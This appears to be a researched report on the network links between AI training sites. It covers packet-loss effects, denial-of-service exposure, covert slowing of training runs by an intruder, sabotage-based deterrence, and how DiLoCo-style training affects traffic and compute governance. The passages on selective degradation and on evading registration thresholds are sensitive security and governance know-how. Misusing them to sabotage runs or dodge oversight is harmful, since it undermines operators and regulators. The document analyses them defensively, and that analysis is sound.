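Training clusters usually exchange gradients by remote direct memory access (RDMA). A network card writes the data straight into another machine's memory, so that machine's processor doesn't have to copy it. Engineers developed these cards for networks inside one building, which lose almost no packets. Many cards recover from a loss by go-back-N, a method that resends the missing packet and everything sent after it.

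One lost packet can force the sender to resend all the data in transit. Inside a building that is very little data, so resending it wastes hardly anything. Over 1,100 km of fiber, a packet and its acknowledgement take 11 milliseconds, and in that time a full 400 Gbps wavelength carries about 61,000 packets of 9,000 bytes, all of which may have to be sent again.

Prasanna (2026), in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, gives a simple estimate of the waste:

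Useful share of capacity ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + *p* × *W*)

Here *p* is the fraction of packets lost and *W* is the number in transit on one connection. Applied to the two sites, with a single connection filling each wavelength, the formula gives:

| Packets lost | Useful share of capacity | Step length | Training throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 94% | 20.3 seconds | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 62% | 23.1 seconds | 13% |
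| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 51 seconds | 60% |

So losing 0.01% of the packets would do more damage than losing six of the eight wavelengths. Prasanna works for Lightstorm, a network operator with an interest in selling cleaner links, and describes the formula as a first estimate that leaves out timeouts.

The result also depends heavily on the number of connections. If 100 connections shared each wavelength equally, each would have only about 600 packets in transit, and losing 1 packet in 10,000 would reduce training throughput by 1.5% instead of 60%. But the exchange ends only when the slowest connection finishes. Prasanna calculates that if each of 64 connections has a 1% chance of an unusual delay, 47% of exchanges will have at least one.

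Newer cards can resend only the missing packets. *SDR-RDMA* (Khalilov, Shen and colleagues, 2025) modelled this method on a 400 Gbps link 3,750 km long. A 128 MiB message takes under 3 milliseconds to send, but recovering a lost packet adds at least one 25-millisecond round trip. When the link lost more than 1 packet in 10,000, the message took 3 to 10 times as long as it should. Very large messages were slowed much less, because the card could resend lost packets while it was still sending the rest.

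Variable delay can have the same effect as packet loss. If two packets take different paths, the one sent second may arrive first, and Prasanna notes that older RDMA cards treat an out-of-order packet as a sign that another is missing. A carrier that spreads one connection over paths of unequal length could therefore cause a lot of resending even if no packets are lost.

### What have researchers measured?

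Khalilov and colleagues measured packet loss between two Swiss supercomputer sites about 350 km apart, over a 100 Gbps connection from a publicly funded internet provider. Over three days, they ran 200 trials of 15 seconds for each packet size. Losses ranged from about 0.01% to 1% for 1-kibibyte (1,024-byte) packets, and from 0.1% to more than 10% for 8-kibibyte packets. They suspect congestion in the provider's switches. By contrast, private optical networks lost as few as 1 packet in 100 million in data they cite from 15 Microsoft data centers.

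The Swiss figures come from a single connection, but go-back-N would waste most of the capacity on a path like that one. This alone seems to justify paying for a private optical path for a training link.

Li and colleagues used their fiber spools to measure throughput at different distances. The time for most exchanges rose in proportion to distance, and large messages used much more of the link's capacity than small ones. Their formula divides message size by delay, which limits an 8 MB message over 500 km to about 26 Gbps, however fast the link is. They also found that packets in Meta's own network were more than 20 times as likely to be lost between regions as within a building.

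The best evidence on the combined effect of packet loss and distance is a simulation by Li and colleagues. They modelled a large training run that lost 0.02% of its packets, and raised the one-way delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 km of fiber. The added delay made each step 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with a pipeline split. Without packet loss, it made steps only 7% and 10% longer. The delay between the two example sites is over five times the longest delay in that simulation.

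Operators can reduce the damage in several ways:

- **Sending spare data.** With erasure coding, the sender adds extra pieces from which the receiver can rebuild missing ones without asking for them again. Khalilov and colleagues favor 8 extra pieces for every 32 pieces of data. In their model, this copes with losses above 1%, but the extra pieces make up a fifth of all traffic. On a link that loses fewer than one packet in a million, resending is usually better.
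- **Acknowledging data early.** *MatchRDMA* (2026) keeps the sender working without making it wait for replies from the far end. It reports up to 20 times the throughput of a conventional method between two data centers with 16 links of 100 Gbps, at distances of up to 1,000 km.
- **Leaving spare time.** Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024), in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, calculated that a run split between the US coasts could hide the 30-millisecond delay behind computation if no packets went missing. One extra round trip after a loss could leave the chips waiting, especially on slower links.

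### Can a flood of traffic from the internet stop the run?

In a denial-of-service attack, an attacker sends a target so much traffic or so many requests that it cannot handle legitimate ones. Large attacks usually come from a botnet, a collection of hijacked devices such as cameras and television boxes.

Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* describes an attack that reached 31.4 Tbps, nearly ten times the capacity of the two-site link. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare mitigates record breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack in Q4 2025* calls it the largest attack ever disclosed publicly. The carrier Arelion (2026) reports attacks of up to 6.1 Tbps on its backbone, almost twice the link's capacity.

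Attacks on that scale are rare. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 18.2 million network attacks between July and September 2026, and 98% stayed below 1 Gbps. Only 251, about one in 73,000, exceeded 1 Tbps. That was down from 805 in the previous quarter, and Cloudflare suggests that police action against four botnets may explain the fall. It reports no attack that exceeded the 2025 record.

A small attack could still stop an internet tunnel. An encryptor has to process at least the first message of a key exchange before it can check who sent it, so a flood of these messages can use up its processing power or memory while the link is almost empty. Cloudflare estimates in its report on the first half of 2026 that 100 Mbps is enough to overwhelm an ordinary server. A purpose-built encryptor should do better, but the link's 3.2 Tbps capacity is a poor guide to how many key requests the encryptor can handle.

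Attacks can also harm customers who are not the target. According to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026), floods of billions of packets per second have overwhelmed line cards, the parts of a router that connect it to its links, where protective measures were missing. When a card stops forwarding packets, everyone who depends on it loses service. A carrier virtual network could lose service this way even if its encryptors have no public addresses, because its traffic may share a card with internet traffic.

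| Link | What a flood from the internet can reach | Other remote dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Internet tunnel | The encryptors' addresses, their key-exchange service and every shared router on the route | Public routing and several carriers' control systems |
| Carrier virtual network | Shared routers and line cards, but usually not the encryptors | The carrier's control systems |
| Wavelength | Nothing on the link itself | The carrier's optical control system |
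| Dark fiber or self-built cable | Nothing on the link itself | The customer's own control systems |

A botnet cannot flood a private wavelength, but the wavelength depends on the carrier's control system, the kind of target that groups such as Volt Typhoon have broken into. The customer's encryptors should also have no management connection to the open internet, because that would again give attackers a target they could reach from it.

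Most attacks are short. In Cloudflare's third-quarter data, 96% ended within 10 minutes, and the company has seen record-breaking attacks that lasted only 35 seconds. A 35-second interruption sets training back by about two steps if the software waits, but if it shuts down, restarting loses far more time than the attack itself. One attack in August 2026 lasted 49.7 hours, long enough to prevent about 8,900 steps.

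Cloudflare, which sells protection against such attacks, argues that the protection must be automatic and always on because a person cannot respond within seconds. The argument is sound for attacks this short. The filtering also has to happen in the carrier's network, because an encryptor can discard unwanted packets only after they have filled the connection in front of it.

Training sites are easier to protect than a public website, which has to accept traffic from strangers. The carrier can block everything except traffic between the two encryptors, and can check that packets with site A's address entered its network at site A. The encryptors can limit new key requests and require a sender to prove that its address is genuine before they do any heavy computation. A second connection through another carrier, with separate addresses, gives the sites another route if these measures fail.

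### Could someone slow a run without revealing it?

An intruder who controls a carrier's equipment could interfere just enough to slow the run, a tactic known as selective degradation. If the exchange takes 6 seconds instead of 5, each step grows from 20 to 21 seconds, and a 100-day run takes 105 days. Ten 12-hour cuts would cause the same delay, but the operator would notice each one.

Such a slowdown would have many innocent explanations. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes more than 81% of slowdowns in large training jobs to network congestion. On the Swiss connection, packet loss at the same packet size varied up to a thousandfold between trials. An engineer who saw exchanges take a fifth longer on such a path would probably adjust the software or complain to the provider, and would have little reason to suspect an intruder.

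The usual alarms may not help either. An alarm that compares each step with the average catches a sudden change, but it misses interference that starts on the first day and stays constant, because the average already includes it. The operator therefore needs an expected exchange time that doesn't come from the run itself. The exchange should take 5 seconds, and a test before the run can show how close the real link comes to that.

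Several other measurements can help to separate interference from ordinary faults:

- **Counts at both encryptors.** If site A's encryptor sent more packets than site B's received, the loss happened between them. If the counts match, the problem is inside one of the sites.
- **Optical error rates.** A damaged fiber or dirty connector normally produces more bit errors in the optical equipment. Packet loss without those errors suggests a congested, faulty or tampered device.
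- **Test traffic.** The operator can send packets with the same sizes, priorities and total rate as the gradients when no training is taking place. Congestion caused by the load should appear again. Loss that affects only the real run would be much harder to explain.
- **A second route.** If the operator moves half the traffic to another carrier and only the original half stays slow, the cause lies on the original route.

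These tests are far more conclusive on a private wavelength, where loss should be close to zero and delay almost constant. On the public internet, normal variation in loss and delay could hide a substantial slowdown. Even good measurements only show where the problem is. Finding out whether someone caused it on purpose would require the carrier's logs, which an intruder may have deleted.

No case of selective degradation against a training run appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful attack would look like a network fault and companies seldom publish the causes of their slowdowns. But the idea is still speculative, so an operator with a slow link should check for congestion and bad settings first.

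### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter one another from racing for dominance in AI. A state that saw a rival close to a decisive lead would sabotage the rival's project, and because every state would expect this, none would try to gain such a lead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centers.

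A link between training sites looks like an attractive target for such a strategy. It runs for hundreds of kilometers outside any guarded building, and cutting it endangers fewer people than bombing a data center or power plant. The damage can also be repaired, which might make retaliation less likely.

Reversibility is also a weakness. Critics of the proposal object that sabotage may only delay a determined state, and this objection is especially strong for attacks on links. Delaying the two-site run by 30 days would take sixty 12-hour cuts if both sites paused each time, or 180 if one site kept training alone. After the first few cuts, the operator would probably guard the route, add another or move the whole run to one site.

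Covert degradation could last longer, but it is poorly suited to deterrence because it relies on the operator mistaking it for a fault. A threat works only if the rival knows who is behind the interference and what would make it stop. A state could reveal its involvement afterwards, but it would lose its access and invite retaliation.

Another common objection is that states may not know when to act. Traffic on the link might reveal that a large run is under way, but not what the model will be able to do. Excavators and thieves also cut cables often, and during a crisis a government might mistake such a cut for the start of a sabotage campaign.

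Supporters can reply that the threat covers many other targets, including power supplies, chips and data centers, and that a rival has to worry about all of them together. That is a fair defense of the whole proposal, but it means that links contribute little to it. A state that only cut cables could delay a rival and raise its costs, but it could hardly be confident of stopping a project the rival was determined to finish.

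## Does training that communicates less reduce the exposure?

A training run that uses its link less gives an observer less to record and is disrupted less when the link fails. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites share the changes in their parameters.

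### The DiLoCo update rule

Each round has four stages:

1. All sites start with the same parameters, θ₀.
2. Each site trains alone for *H* steps on its own data. Site *m* ends with parameters θₘ.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The sites then average these differences.
4. An outer optimizer, a rule for turning the average difference into an update, changes θ₀. Every site continues from the result.

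With *M* sites, the rule is:

Δ = (1 ÷ *M*) × Σ (θ₀ − θₘ)

new θ₀ = OuterOpt(θ₀, Δ)

Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50, and after *H* steps it is 0.46 at site A and 0.42 at site B. The differences from the starting value are 0.04 and 0.08, so their average, Δ, is 0.06. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts Δ from 0.50 and gets 0.44, the average of the two sites' values. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) notes that Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the new one.

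The sites exchange one number per parameter, so each exchange between the two example sites would still carry 2 TB each way. They send less data overall because they exchange only once every *H* steps.

The longer the sites work alone, the further their copies drift apart and the less useful the average of those copies becomes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as the tradeoff for DiLoCo's reduced communication. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight machines with 100 Mbps connections. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

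| Steps between exchanges | Share of time spent computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.17 |

The original DiLoCo experiments had more encouraging results, with only a small loss of quality at up to 500 steps between exchanges, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The results in the table come from fairly short runs of 10 billion tokens in a substantially different setting. A developer would have to test its own model to find a safe interval.

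Quality also falls as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If the loss follows the curve Epoch uses to extrapolate to more sites, two sites would need about 14% more computation than one to reach the same quality.

### How Streaming DiLoCo spreads the exchange

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but leaves the bursts as large as before. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, keeps the same update rule but divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges each at a different step. With 100 equal fragments and a 100-step interval, the example sites would send 20 GB every step instead of 2 TB every hundredth step.

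The chips keep computing while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. Douillard and colleagues found that a short delay made little difference to the model.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo continues without a site

In both versions, every site still has to wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait. Google calls each independent group of chips a learner. A program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared parameters.

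After every step, each learner sends the syncer a short progress report and goes straight on to the next step. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. That minimum can be one, though the syncer allows a short grace period for others if there is time. It then collects the fragment from the learners that reported and gives each of them a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

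If one learner has processed twice as many tokens as another in the same number of steps, its update counts four times as much. A missing learner gets a weight of zero. The syncer combines the updates, applies the outer optimizer and sends out the new fragment, which each learner uses to overwrite its own copy.

A learner that returns after a long absence first copies the current parameters and optimizer state from a healthy learner. The other learners continue training while it catches up.

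### What did Google train, and what did it simulate?

Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post announcing the system. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data center, and more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronous training over the same connections. The Decoupled DiLoCo team admits that the speed comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large synchronous run would arrange more bandwidth in advance.

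The team also compared the quality of models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Average scores on text tests were within 0.7 points of those from conventional training. Scores on image tests were 0.8 to 2.1 points lower at all three sizes, but the gap disappeared when the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Acker and colleagues had earlier found that their version of DiLoCo produced worse models than conventional training, so the details of the method seem to matter.

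One team cut each exchanged number from 16 bits to 4, which raised the prediction error of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%. Cutting to 2 bits raised the error by 32%, which the team considered unacceptable. Other teams send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange.

Google's best-known bandwidth figures come from a simulation of training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, conventional training needed 198 Gbps, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbps, or 0.84 Gbps with 4-bit compression.

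The results for up to 2.4 million chips are also simulated. The team used only thousands of real chips and calculated how often a larger cluster would fail. The table gives the resulting goodput. "Elastic" training continues with fewer chips after a failure.

| Simulated chips | Conventional | Conventional, elastic | 2 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% | 98% |
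| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 70% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 54% | 80% |

Douillard compares 88% with 27%, but elastic training, which reaches 58%, is the fairer comparison. The simulation also assumes that every chip fails once a year, whereas Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs, or one failure per GPU every 3.4 years. The gain for a two-site run with 100,000 GPUs would therefore probably be smaller than any in the table.

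### The two-site run at 11 Gbps

Suppose the example sites keep their 15 seconds of computation per step but exchange updates only every 100 steps, spreading each exchange over the whole round:

- Length of a round: 100 × 15 = 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes
- At 16 bits per parameter: 16,000 gigabits ÷ 1,500 = 10.7 Gbps each way
- At 4 bits per parameter: 4,000 gigabits ÷ 1,500 = 2.7 Gbps each way

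| | Synchronous | DiLoCo, 16 bits | DiLoCo, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data per exchange, each way | 2 TB | 2 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Average rate, each way | 0.8 Tbps | 11 Gbps | 2.7 Gbps |
| Data per day, each way | 8.6 PB | 115 TB | 29 TB |
| Reduction | None | 75 times | 300 times |

The run also completes 5,760 steps a day, compared with 4,320 for the synchronous run, because the chips no longer wait for the link. Even if it needs 14% more computation to reach the same quality, it would finish slightly sooner. This comparison is uncertain because the example model is more than 80 times as large as the one Google trained across regions.

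An 11 Gbps link would be too small in practice. In Google's system, a returning learner must catch up within one round. The example model's full state is 14 TB, and sending it within 25 minutes takes about 75 Gbps. The operator would probably want a 100 Gbps link, still only 1/32 of the original capacity.

### Which risks become smaller?

Constant-rate padding becomes much more practical when training communicates less. The ditto system of Meier and colleagues carried up to 90 Gbps of equal-sized packets on a 100 Gbps link, so one device of that speed at each site would be enough. On a metered network at one cent per gigabyte, a constant 12 Gbps in both directions would cost about $260,000 over 100 days, compared with about $69 million to keep the original 3.2 Tbps link full. However, a 12 Gbps tunnel would need a separate arrangement for sending the full state to a returning site.

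Lost packets also do less damage. A single connection at 11 Gbps has about 1,600 packets in transit. If the network loses 1 packet in 10,000, Prasanna's formula gives that connection a useful share of 86%, compared with 14% for one that fills a 400 Gbps wavelength. The operator could make up the shortfall at 11 Gbps with a little spare capacity.

Short outages do almost no harm to a run that uses DiLoCo. The synchronous run loses 30 steps in a 10-minute outage, but with DiLoCo both sites keep training and at worst combine their updates 40 steps late. To slow the DiLoCo run by delaying packets, an attacker would have to delay them by minutes rather than seconds.

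A 12-hour cut is more serious, because each site would take 2,880 steps alone. The copies might drift so far apart that the operator would do better to discard one site's work. Google's simulations do not test this, because they remove chips, whereas a cut cable leaves two working sites that cannot reach each other. If both kept updating the shared model, there would be two versions of it, so the operator has to decide beforehand which site's version would count.

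### Which risks grow?

Training that communicates less still produces a regular traffic pattern unless the traffic is padded. Epoch AI reports that in INTELLECT-1, a training run that the company Prime Intellect conducted over the internet, machines trained separately for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7. Flow records made only once a minute could easily show that 45-minute cycle.

Streaming DiLoCo removes the large bursts but can again reveal the length of a step. On a 100 Gbps link, each 20 GB fragment would take 1.6 seconds to send, followed by 13.4 seconds with almost no traffic. In Google's models, one fragment was much larger than the others because it held the layer that turns tokens into numbers. A larger transfer once per round could reveal the number of steps in a round, though in a trillion-parameter model that layer would probably be too small a share of the total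 to stand out.

Training that communicates less makes the ciphertext cheaper to record. Enough hard drives for 100 days of traffic would cost about $460,000 instead of $35 million. A state could then afford to record many such links in the hope of decrypting the traffic later.

Recorded traffic could also be more valuable. Rebuilding a model from recorded gradients requires nearly every exchange, but Decoupled DiLoCo's syncer sends the updated parameters, one fragment at a time. If those messages cross the link between sites, a single decrypted round contains the whole model. The operator can avoid this by keeping part of the syncer at each site so that only the differences cross the link during normal training, although a returning site still needs a full copy of the model.

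Lower traffic volume also makes it tempting to replace a private wavelength with a tunnel over the public internet. The sites would then lose any optical encryption of the whole payload and become exposed to route diversion and traffic floods. Attacks large enough to fill the smaller connection are far more common than attacks that could fill 3.2 Tbps.

DiLoCo also makes it easier to use many small sites, and each one adds a carrier, an encryptor and a set of keys that someone could attack. But an 11 Gbps flow between two busy offices is similar in size to plenty of ordinary traffic, so it is harder to notice than a dedicated 3.2 Tbps link.

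An operator can avoid all of these changes. If it adopts DiLoCo but keeps the same two sites, a private link and padding, it gets most of the benefit with little new exposure.

### How far does internet-based training trail the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The biggest active network it found had about 300 times less computing power than a frontier data center.

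Internet-based runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would have to gather an enormous number of chips. Based on the Bitcoin network and Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, Epoch thinks internet-based networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. It does not expect them to catch up this decade.

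Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, names Covenant-72B as the largest published DiLoCo-based run. The model has 72.7 billion parameters, more than any model on Epoch's list, but training it took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch had already given for those models. This suggests that the models are getting larger, but not yet that the gap is shrinking.

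Epoch thinks low bandwidth is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of chips. Large companies already have the chips, but Epoch expects them to keep building efficient data centers with fast connections. They may still run DiLoCo between their own sites to cope with failures or use older hardware.

### Does less traffic make a run harder to regulate?

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that a government can find where developers train the largest models. An 11 Gbps flow between two large data centers does not stand out the way a 3.2 Tbps link does. Scher and Thiergart suggested giving groups of chips connections too slow to carry gradients, but training methods that need so much less bandwidth weaken that idea.

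Rahman concludes that a determined developer could train AI models above the thresholds in existing laws without using any site large enough to require registration under current proposals. Rahman bases this on a computer model that extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the AI model. Rahman recommends registries of AI chips, whistleblower programs and inspections, alongside conventional intelligence work.

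The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are less worried. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers that can supply enough computing power for frontier models, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power.

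Transformer also argues that secret sites would need huge amounts of fiber, and that the construction would be easy to spot. DiLoCo undermines this argument, but the argument about chips still holds, because spreading a run over more sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs and, if anything, increases it through lost efficiency. Rahman and the two researchers disagree about how serious the problem is, but all three want governments to track chips.

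Reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder still, because a developer can spread the work of generating answers across many places. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that researchers do not yet understand reinforcement learning as well as the older kind of training.
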